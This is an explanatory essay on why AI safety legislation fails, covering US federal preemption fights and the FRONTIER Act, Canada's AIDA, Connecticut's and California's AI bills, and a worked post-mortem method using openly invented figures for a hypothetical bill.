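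The two defeats are therefore evidence against the simple claim that industry decides outcomes, but they don't show that companies are weak. A ban on state AI laws passed one chamber within weeks of first appearing, and after the second defeat Trump gave the ban's supporters much of what they wanted by executive order.

### A draft with something for everyone to dislike

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a blueprint for a federal AI law. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republicans disagreed about whether to make platforms liable for harm to children, how to protect creators whose work AI companies use for training, and what to do about data centers. Democrats disagreed over a moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

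On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with four other members. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy the models. According to an explanatory document from Trahan's office, the bill would preempt laws including a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

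In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required twice-yearly audits of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The California and New York laws that the draft would have replaced require no such audits.

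Both halves of the bargain drew opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state before she released the text, and its president called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Companies wanted one national rule, though not necessarily this one, so the draft's failure is not clearly a defeat for industry.

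Boudreaux (2026), in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*, reports that leaders of both parties responded coolly to the 269-page bill because they wanted something more robust than a piecemeal approach. That complaint is odd given the bill's length, and neither party's leaders had produced an alternative by August.

The sponsors tried again on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described as part of the same framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed the bill's outside checks on developers but objected that it still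 displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

| Proposal | Main backers | Main opponents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 tax bill | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, musicians' groups | Deleted by the Senate; the tax bill became law without it |
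| Preemption in the 2025 defense bill | Trump, Scalise, Cruz, Leading the Future | Most Democrats, Hawley and some other Republicans, state officials | Left out; the executive order followed |
| Great American AI Act draft | Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues | ARI, Alliance for Secure AI, unions, some industry groups | Sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | The same six members | ARI, unless sponsors change it | Still in committee in September; lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts it |

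Preemption still faces opposition. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) says that more than 250 state lawmakers recently opposed federal efforts to override their AI laws, and that both legislators and lobbyists had begun to see preemption as a losing issue with voters.

### Why contested bills need more time

Competing priorities are hard to separate from opposition, because how much time a bill needs depends on how many people object to it.

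House leaders can bring up a popular bill under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, but requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects. If one objects, leaders may need several days of floor time and 60 votes to end debate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed both chambers by the faster procedures in 2025. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* found that bills to help small businesses adopt AI were moving while the larger argument over regulation stalled. If a contested AI bill ran out of time, its opponents may have caused this by making it slow to pass.

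In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a senior California Democrat, said he could not name a law passed under the House's Republican leaders that term with "any guardrails on AI" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act is arguably one, since it makes platforms remove intimate deepfakes, but no law on the safety of the models themselves had passed that term.

Committee jurisdiction also slows bills. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce. Obernolte chairs a subcommittee of the Science Committee but controls neither full committee's schedule.

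The House had less time than usual in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP faces growing legislative backlog ahead of midterms* (2026) reported in June that leaders had canceled nine of the past 17 scheduled voting days because of divisions among Republicans. On June 30 they canceled votes again and sent members home early. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes this to some Republicans blocking the annual defense bill because they wanted to add a voter ID measure. By September the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills and the Senate had not brought any to the floor, according to Lee (2026) in *On the Hill*.

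AI bills also competed with other bills for the remaining time. Semafor's *Republicans punt Trump’s difficult agenda to fall* (2026) reported that Thune planned to use part of September for bills on cryptocurrency and college sports. Wu (2026), in *House Republicans may stick around*, expected the House to act only on must-pass bills. Representative Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, told Wu that measures on AI data centers deserved debate, but he didn't know if the House could manage it before the end of the year.

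### Three questions about lack of time

A full calendar explains a bill's failure only if the bill would have used the time. Three questions help to check this.

| Question | If the bill ran out of time | If time was an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| How far had it moved? | It had cleared committee or was close to a vote | It had never had a hearing or a committee vote |
| Did rival bills get time? | Only more urgent or earlier bills did | Newer or less urgent bills on similar subjects did |
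| Did legislators revive it when time returned? | They brought back much the same text soon after | They let it go or started again |

None of these questions is decisive. The third is usually the most useful because it involves a change in the calendar, though an election often changes the legislators too.

Axios (2024) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of 2024, but that Senate Republicans walked away after winning the November election. The Senate still had time left, and Republicans could expect better terms once they controlled the chamber. Schumer's account, which is partisan, attributes the failure to the Republicans' choice rather than a lack of time.

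The government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed AI bills in Congress, but something else kept them from advancing. R Street Institute's *Shutdown could delay Congress ‘getting serious’ about AI policy* named two stalled bills, Cruz's plan to waive some rules for AI companies that test new products and Hawley's plan for risk evaluations. If the shutdown had been the main obstacle, we would expect AI bills to have advanced once it ended in November. Nine months later, however, Boudreaux found that no federal framework had got out of committee in either chamber.

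### The House recess of September 2026

On September 1, 2026, Johnson told reporters he would not cancel any business scheduled for that month, but two days later he canceled the last two weeks of September votes. ABC Audio's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026) reports that this left four days of business, September 14 to 17, before the November 3 elections, and that sparse calendars are normal in election years. The House had just passed government funding through December 11, which was Johnson's main goal.

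The following week, current and former Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill humanity within a decade. Axios reported that a draft letter from Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, asked Johnson to bring the House back at once and keep it in session until it advanced AI safeguards. The House had already planned to be away for about seven weeks, so Johnson can't have scheduled the recess to escape this demand, but he could have changed it afterward, as he had changed the schedule days before.

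CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) quotes supporters of delaying the recess, who argued that people could reasonably disagree about how to regulate AI but not about whether Congress must act. But a House kept in session would have had to agree on a particular bill, and NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found that Republicans had not reached a consensus. By September 16 the letter had 107 signatures, all from Democrats. Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, quotes Trahan saying that the proposals were ready and lacked only "the willpower to move them forward". Johnson signaled that the recess would go ahead, and the House left the next day.

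The FRONTIER Act was a long way from passing. Its sponsors had introduced it eight weeks earlier, and it still needed committee approval, a House vote, Senate action and the president's signature. Two more weeks of sessions would almost certainly not have been enough to pass a contested bill.

Time was short enough to delay even bills that House leaders wanted. Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) lists the defense bill, the renewal of warrantless surveillance powers and the farm bill among those put off until after the election. But Johnson still planned a vote that week on one AI-related bill, intended to stop data centers from raising household energy costs, which voters were already complaining about.

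Johnson also gave reporters a reason unrelated to time. He said that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. A speaker who thinks companies should regulate themselves will probably not schedule a safety bill even when the House has time for it. It is harder to claim that he was acting for the companies, because leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently supported independent checks on how they develop AI, according to NPR.

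Democrats had less reason to accept a compromise on preemption in September because they expected to win at least one chamber in November and could then write the bill themselves, on better terms, in January. Senate Republicans had reasoned in much the same way in 2024. Publicly demanding a vote carried no risk for Democrats, since they knew Johnson would refuse, though the signers may still have been sincere.

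A House majority can force a vote without the speaker's help through a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from its committee if 218 members sign. The House had used one that year to pass aid to Ukraine, when 18 Republicans joined nearly every Democrat. The recess letter had fewer than half the signatures a petition needs, and it asked signers for much less than support for a specific text. So Johnson's control of the calendar was probably not the only obstacle. If supporters had privately counted 218 votes for the FRONTIER Act, that would be strong evidence that the calendar and the speaker stopped it.

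The third question will be hard to answer clearly. The House returned on November 9 for a session with five scheduled weeks, but the postponed bills and the December 11 funding deadline took priority. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will hold both chambers from January. If they pass something like the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the change of party will be as good an explanation as the new calendar. Duball mentions early talk among House Democrats of a bipartisan AI group, which would at least show whether the new leaders are willing to spend time on the subject. It would be more revealing if Democrats controlled the calendar and still left the bill in committee, because nobody could then blame the previous speaker.

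### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's AI bill is the best example of one that lapsed because the legislative session ended. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the third and last part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, ending the session. Unfinished government bills lapse at prorogation unless they are revived in the next session. Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election the day before Parliament was due to return, so the House of Commons had no chance to revive C-27.

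Prorogation was the last event before AIDA died, but the bill would probably have died within months without it, even if Trudeau had stayed. The House had sent C-27 to its industry committee in April 2023. After 20 months, the committee was still working through the clauses on privacy and had not reached those on AI. The bill then needed a final vote in the House and approval by the Senate. An election was due by October 2025, and the main opposition parties had said they would vote to bring down the government.

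The committee's record suggests that it was not simply too busy. Bill C-34, on national security reviews of foreign investment, came from the same minister, François-Philippe Champagne, and went to the same committee. He introduced it almost six months after C-27, and it became law in March 2024. C-34 was shorter and less disputed, which makes it the kind of bill to look for when asking the second question about lack of time. A procedural fight paralyzed the House in the autumn of 2024, but C-27 was in committee then, and committees could still meet.

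The bill's drafting made the committee's job harder. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations, so nobody could tell from the text which companies it covered. The official enforcing it would have worked under the same minister responsible for promoting the industry. The bill mostly covered harm to individuals, not harm to groups or to democratic institutions. The government had also introduced it without broad public consultation, and civil liberties groups, unions and Indigenous organizations all complained about this.

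In late 2023, more than a year after introducing the bill, Champagne conceded part of this and proposed amendments that defined seven classes of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added rules for general-purpose AI. The committee then had to study what was in effect a new bill. In 2024, a coalition of civil society groups still wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and consult properly. By the reasoning used for Colorado's law, this suggests that the definition was a real flaw, but that critics objected more to who had written the bill and who would enforce it.

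Companies did not have a single position on AIDA either. In 2023, a group of AI researchers and business leaders urged Parliament to pass it quickly. In early 2024, representatives of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told the committee that parts of the amended version were too broad. Some of them wanted the bill amended to match other countries' rules, not defeated. If industry did want AIDA defeated, it had little need to act, because the opposition parties together outnumbered the government on the committee and disagreed with it about the privacy clauses that came first.

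Putting AI and privacy in one bill therefore probably did more damage to AIDA than prorogation. A separate AI bill might also have failed, given the criticism, but legislators would at least have debated its clauses. The committee's minutes are public, so a researcher could measure how much of its time went to privacy. If most of the delay came from disputes unrelated to AI, AIDA's supporters could reasonably blame competing priorities, though the competing priority was another part of the same bill.

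After winning the 2025 election, the Liberals could have reintroduced AIDA. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said in June that the government would not bring it back in its old form and wanted to put less emphasis on regulation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that governments revive 60 percent of the bills that fail only because they run out of time and 20 percent of those that fail for other reasons. Solomon's decision would then be twice as likely if AIDA had failed for other reasons than if it had only run out of time (80 percent versus 40 percent). The ratio should be lower in this case, because the government may have had new reasons not to want the bill. The prime minister had changed, and the new US administration was urging other governments not to regulate AI heavily.

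## What should advocates of AI safety law infer from a failed bill?

After AIDA lapsed, Canada's government dropped it. American sponsors usually try again, and what they change depends on why they think the bill failed. Each change has its own drawbacks if they are wrong about the cause.

| What stopped the bill | What to do next | Cost if something else stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafting | Rewrite the clause but keep the duty | A session spent on wording while the real obstacle stays |
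| Industry influence | Recruit allies whom the same decision-maker needs | Allies add demands, and a real defect stays in the text |
| One hostile chair or governor | Change venue: another committee, another bill or the ballot | The same objection returns at a later stage |
| Doubt about federal law | Get a legal opinion, or keep to subjects that Washington leaves to the states | The sponsor gives up scope to answer an argument that decided nothing |
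| Lack of time or money | Introduce the bill earlier and name a source of funds | Opponents get another year to organize |

Some of these mistakes are easier to undo than others. Asking for an earlier hearing does little harm even if the calendar was not the problem. Deleting a duty is hard to reverse, because opponents treat the last version of a bill as the starting point for the next, as the California Chamber of Commerce did with SB 947. A sponsor should be more confident in a diagnosis before cutting a provision than before taking any other step in the table.

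### Connecticut's lost session

Senator Maroney, the sponsor of Connecticut's SB 2, weakened the bill, but its wording was probably not the main obstacle. On the day of the Senate vote in May 2025, he replaced the required steps against algorithmic discrimination with protection from punitive damages for companies that followed recognized standards. Hours later he deleted those sections, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. Governor Lamont still threatened a veto, and the House speaker never called the bill.

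No amendment could have met several of the administration's objections, because they applied to any AI law Connecticut might have passed at that point, however weak. Lamont told reporters that he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". CT Mirror (2025) reported that his chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, thought it was "too early" to regulate and that a state with 1 percent of the US population shouldn't be among the first to do so.

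Narrowing the bill was defensible, and Lamont called the changes "constructive" the next day. But Maroney had given up the most important part of his bill without a commitment from Lamont. When CT Mirror asked whether the changes would avoid a veto, Maroney answered, "It would be my hope."

In 2026 Maroney instead added parts of two bills that Lamont had requested to his own bill, SB 5. These included rules on young people's use of social media and chatbots, and a program that would let companies test new products under state supervision. Lamont could no longer veto Maroney's rules without also vetoing provisions he had requested. Attorney General William Tong had also backed many of Maroney's ideas in the first days of the session. The House passed the bill 131–17, and the governor's office said he would sign it, according to CT Mirror.

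The Senate passed both the 2025 and 2026 bills by 32–4, so its support can't explain why only one reached a House vote. This strengthens the case that an expected veto stopped the 2025 bill, but it isn't conclusive, because the bills' texts differed and legislators of both parties had become more worried about AI by 2026.

Maroney blamed himself in 2025, telling Pluribus News that "I didn't do the work necessary to build a bigger coalition". This is more believable than blaming an opponent, because people rarely invent faults of their own. But he needed Lamont's signature the following year, which gave him a reason not to blame the governor. The bigger coalition he had built in the Senate hadn't helped, because he lacked Lamont's support.

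### Moving a bill to friendlier ground

Parts of Maroney's agenda became law in 2025 by other routes. Legislators put a ban on sharing fake intimate images into the state budget. A privacy law, SB 1295, let people opt out of automated systems that use their personal data to make important decisions about housing, insurance, health care or jobs. Lamont accepted these rules the same year he opposed SB 2.

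In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) call a sponsor's search for a more favorable subject area "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and familiar arguments around a subject such as insurance or policing. AI touches many subjects, so sponsors can often choose among subsystems.

Researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 to learn why early state AI bills were often bipartisan. They got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, about 2 percent of those contacted, and none from California or Texas. Of those who answered, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government rules over lighter oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. The 65 percent figure would have a margin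 of error of about 8 points even if the respondents were a random sample, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. They also answered before ChatGPT existed.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four cases of AI regulation that states enacted from 2019 to 2022. They looked for four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how sponsors defined the problem, which policy tool they chose, who took part in the debate, and which subsystem the bill fell into.

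In Idaho, a Republican sponsor's bill required proof that software used in pretrial release decisions was free of bias. Opponents disputed that bias was the problem. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept public access to information about how the tools worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. A trade association for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped write the bill. Advocates looking for a rival coalition may therefore find allies in industries that AI could disrupt.

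Two Colorado bills allow a comparison within one state. In 2021 the legislature considered a bill on insurers' use of algorithms, framed around discrimination. Insurance associations opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricted facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it.

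The insurance bill contained every partisan trigger but became law because Democrats controlled the legislature. Avoiding such triggers therefore matters most to sponsors who need votes from the other party. It would have helped less with Newsom, Hochul or Lamont, all Democrats who objected to bills from Democratic legislatures.

All four cases are laws that passed. Jacobson and colleagues chose them partly because enacted bills leave fuller records. They argue that the same partisan mechanisms should operate in bills that fail, but acknowledge that they can't observe bills that partisan conflict stopped. Suppose, with invented figures, that sponsors present 40 bills as transparency measures and 10 as measures against bias, and that 10 percent of each kind pass. A researcher who studied only the five new laws would find four presented as transparency measures and one as a measure against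 bias, and might conclude that the transparency label makes a bill more likely to pass, even though both kinds passed at the same rate.

### What advocates and critics concluded about SB 1047

Campaigners, critics and the sponsor all published explanations of the SB 1047 veto, and the successor bill, SB 53, later tested some of them.

The three groups that co-sponsored SB 1047 responded on the day of the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of "the deep pocketed tech industry". The other two groups named no cause. The statement listed the bill's supporters, including over 70 academics, more than 180 artists and several large unions. The coalition was broad, but it included no one whose help Newsom clearly needed at that moment. California's labor federation was on the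 list, but unions had more leverage over him in 2026.

Astral Codex Ten blamed SB 1047's failure on donors with decades of political connections. The blog argued that sponsors had already weakened the bill a great deal, and doubted that further weakening would win over any hidden group of opponents. The later SB 53 left out the liability provisions, which tested this prediction. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 1047's opponents then complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047, said that some of them were "never going to be happy".

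Astral Codex Ten was mostly right about the opponents, but Newsom's opinion mattered most, and he signed the weaker bill.

Astral Codex Ten also tested the opponents' warnings that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. After the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq. Traders on a prediction market had put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33 percent, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of the damage that investors expected from the bill. An expected loss of 1 or 2 percent would have been too small to detect, but a devastating one should have shown up in the prices. If opponents fight this hard over a modest cost, a sponsor can't assume that reducing the cost will end their opposition.

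Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that it was too sweeping. He noted that its rules requiring data centers to identify their customers had hardly been debated. He advised supporters to split it into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency, and to avoid joining unions and campaigners against disinformation in a broad "anti-AI" movement.

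Wiener's account matches much of this. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that liability "didn't fly" and that he had restarted with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047. Agreement between a sponsor and a critic is better evidence than either account alone, because they gain from different explanations. Ball's warning about unions has held up less well, since unions helped to pass SB 947 and several other AI laws in 2026.

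Two free-market groups focused on the bill's basic design. R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* objected that SB 1047 regulated what AI systems could do instead of the harm they caused, and that it reached companies outside California. Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA’s SB1047* made similar objections and drew a lesson against "preemptive" rules. But SB 53 also applies to models before they cause harm, and to companies based elsewhere that do business in California. These may be good arguments against both bills, but they don't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

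Critics accused Wiener of writing SB 1047 in secret. He said on a podcast that he published an outline in 2023 and texted the link to investors and technology executives, but got almost no response. He said he also sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, and that some of them had called it reasonable. This account serves his interests, but he could prove it with the dated messages. If he is right, sponsors shouldn't assume that people who don't respond to an early outline accept the bill.

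### Narrow the bill or hold out?

After a defeat, advocates often disagree about whether to accept a weaker bill. The case for accepting one is that legislators can add to it later. In 2019, Illinois required employers to notify applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, it required some of those employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and only a small group of Republicans opposed the change. Connecticut may be a second example. Two months after SB 5 passed, Maroney and two other Senate leaders praised a stricter Illinois law on AI developers and promised to seek something similar in 2027 (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law*, 2026).

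The opposing argument is that a weak law can make a stronger one less likely. Jacobson and colleagues call some early agreement on AI a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may support a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans support it because it accepts the use of AI and may prevent stricter rules. One Illinois Democrat worried that notice alone would give employers cover to use biased systems. Legislators can also weaken a law they have already passed, as in Colorado.

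A narrowed bill can contain substantial concessions. A staff analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and barred local governments from regulating frontier models. The last change ruled out local regulation, which advocates might have wanted to pursue later.

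After the SB 1047 veto, Kohler and Klaus suggested a middle course that would leave companies room to experiment but keep a legal minimum of transparency and care, along with outside checks on what companies report. SB 53 kept the transparency requirement but dropped most of the rest.

In California, New York and Colorado, governors signed the weaker versions. That doesn't prove that holding out fails, because those sponsors didn't try it. Newsom had become much more willing to regulate AI by September 2026, so a sponsor who waited might have got a stronger law than SB 53, but only after another year without one. The evidence is better on how to narrow a bill. Maroney cut his in 2025 without getting a promise in return, and the House didn't pass it. In 2026 he had a deal with the governor before the final votes. A sponsor should ask whoever can stop the bill for a specific commitment in exchange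 for each major cut.

### A procedure for post-mortems

Campaigners can avoid many of these mistakes if they start the post-mortem before the bill fails.

1. **Write down predictions.** Before each hearing or signing decision, estimate how likely the bill is to fail there and why. For each explanation, note what evidence should appear if it is right.
2. **Keep a dated log.** Record every contact, every request for an amendment and the version of the text it concerned. Include messages that got no reply, and note what each person offered in return for a change.
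3. **Ask the other side.** After the session, ask opponents and the decision-maker's staff what they would have accepted. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress clients, so check their answers against the log.
4. **Include bills that passed.** Look for successful bills with the same opponents, chair or governor. If the same companies fought a bill that became law, their opposition wasn't enough by itself.
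5. **Give ranges.** Have someone from outside the campaign assign the probabilities, try several starting points, and name the fact that would change the answer most.

The defeat of the federal moratorium on state AI laws shows why it helps to ask opponents what happened. Zvi Mowshowitz first thought the Senate voted 99–1 because senators were rushing to abandon an unpopular idea. After publishing *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he saw an account by Neil Chilson, with whom he disagrees on many things, that senators had staged the lopsided vote to save face. Mowshowitz found this credible and rewrote his ending. He also warned that blocking a bad bill takes a different coalition from passing a good one, so advocates shouldn't assume from that victory that they have the votes to pass their own law.

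### The procedure on an invented bill

Suppose HB 100 would require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors. A policy committee approves it 8–3, but in May the fiscal committee holds it without a vote. Before the hearing, the campaigners had written down how likely each explanation would be if the committee held the bill. Each explanation named a different main obstacle, so only one could be true. The middle rows of the table estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. Every figure here is invented.

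| | Money or time | Industry influence | Drafting | Federal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the hearing | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| The committee released three costlier bills that day | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A trade association met the chair four days earlier | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The committee's staff never asked for changes to the text | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability afterward | 15% | 67% | 6% | 11% |

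An outsider who started with a 15 percent probability that industry influence was the main obstacle, and 55 percent for money or time, would end up at 47 percent for industry influence. The campaigners should therefore say there is a roughly 45 to 70 percent probability that it was the main obstacle.

The most likely cause doesn't determine the best response, because some responses work better than others. The next table gives the estimated chance that HB 100 passes the following year. Each of the first four columns assumes a different obstacle was the real one, and the last two average those estimates using the campaigners' probabilities and the outsider's.

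| Response | Money or time | Industry | Drafting | Federal | Campaigners' average | Outsider's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the text | 20% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 17% |
| Recruit allies the chair needs | 20% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 29% | 26% |
| Find funding and file early | 60% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| Drop the audits | 35% | 50% | 35% | 30% | 45% | 41% |

Dropping the audits gives the bill its best chance, but it is worth doing only if the campaigners value a law without audits at least about two thirds as much as one with them (29 ÷ 45). Otherwise, recruiting allies is the better choice. On the outsider's figures, finding funding works almost as well as recruiting allies, and the campaigners could do both. Asking the chair's staff whether a source of funds would have been enough to release the bill might show them which to do first.
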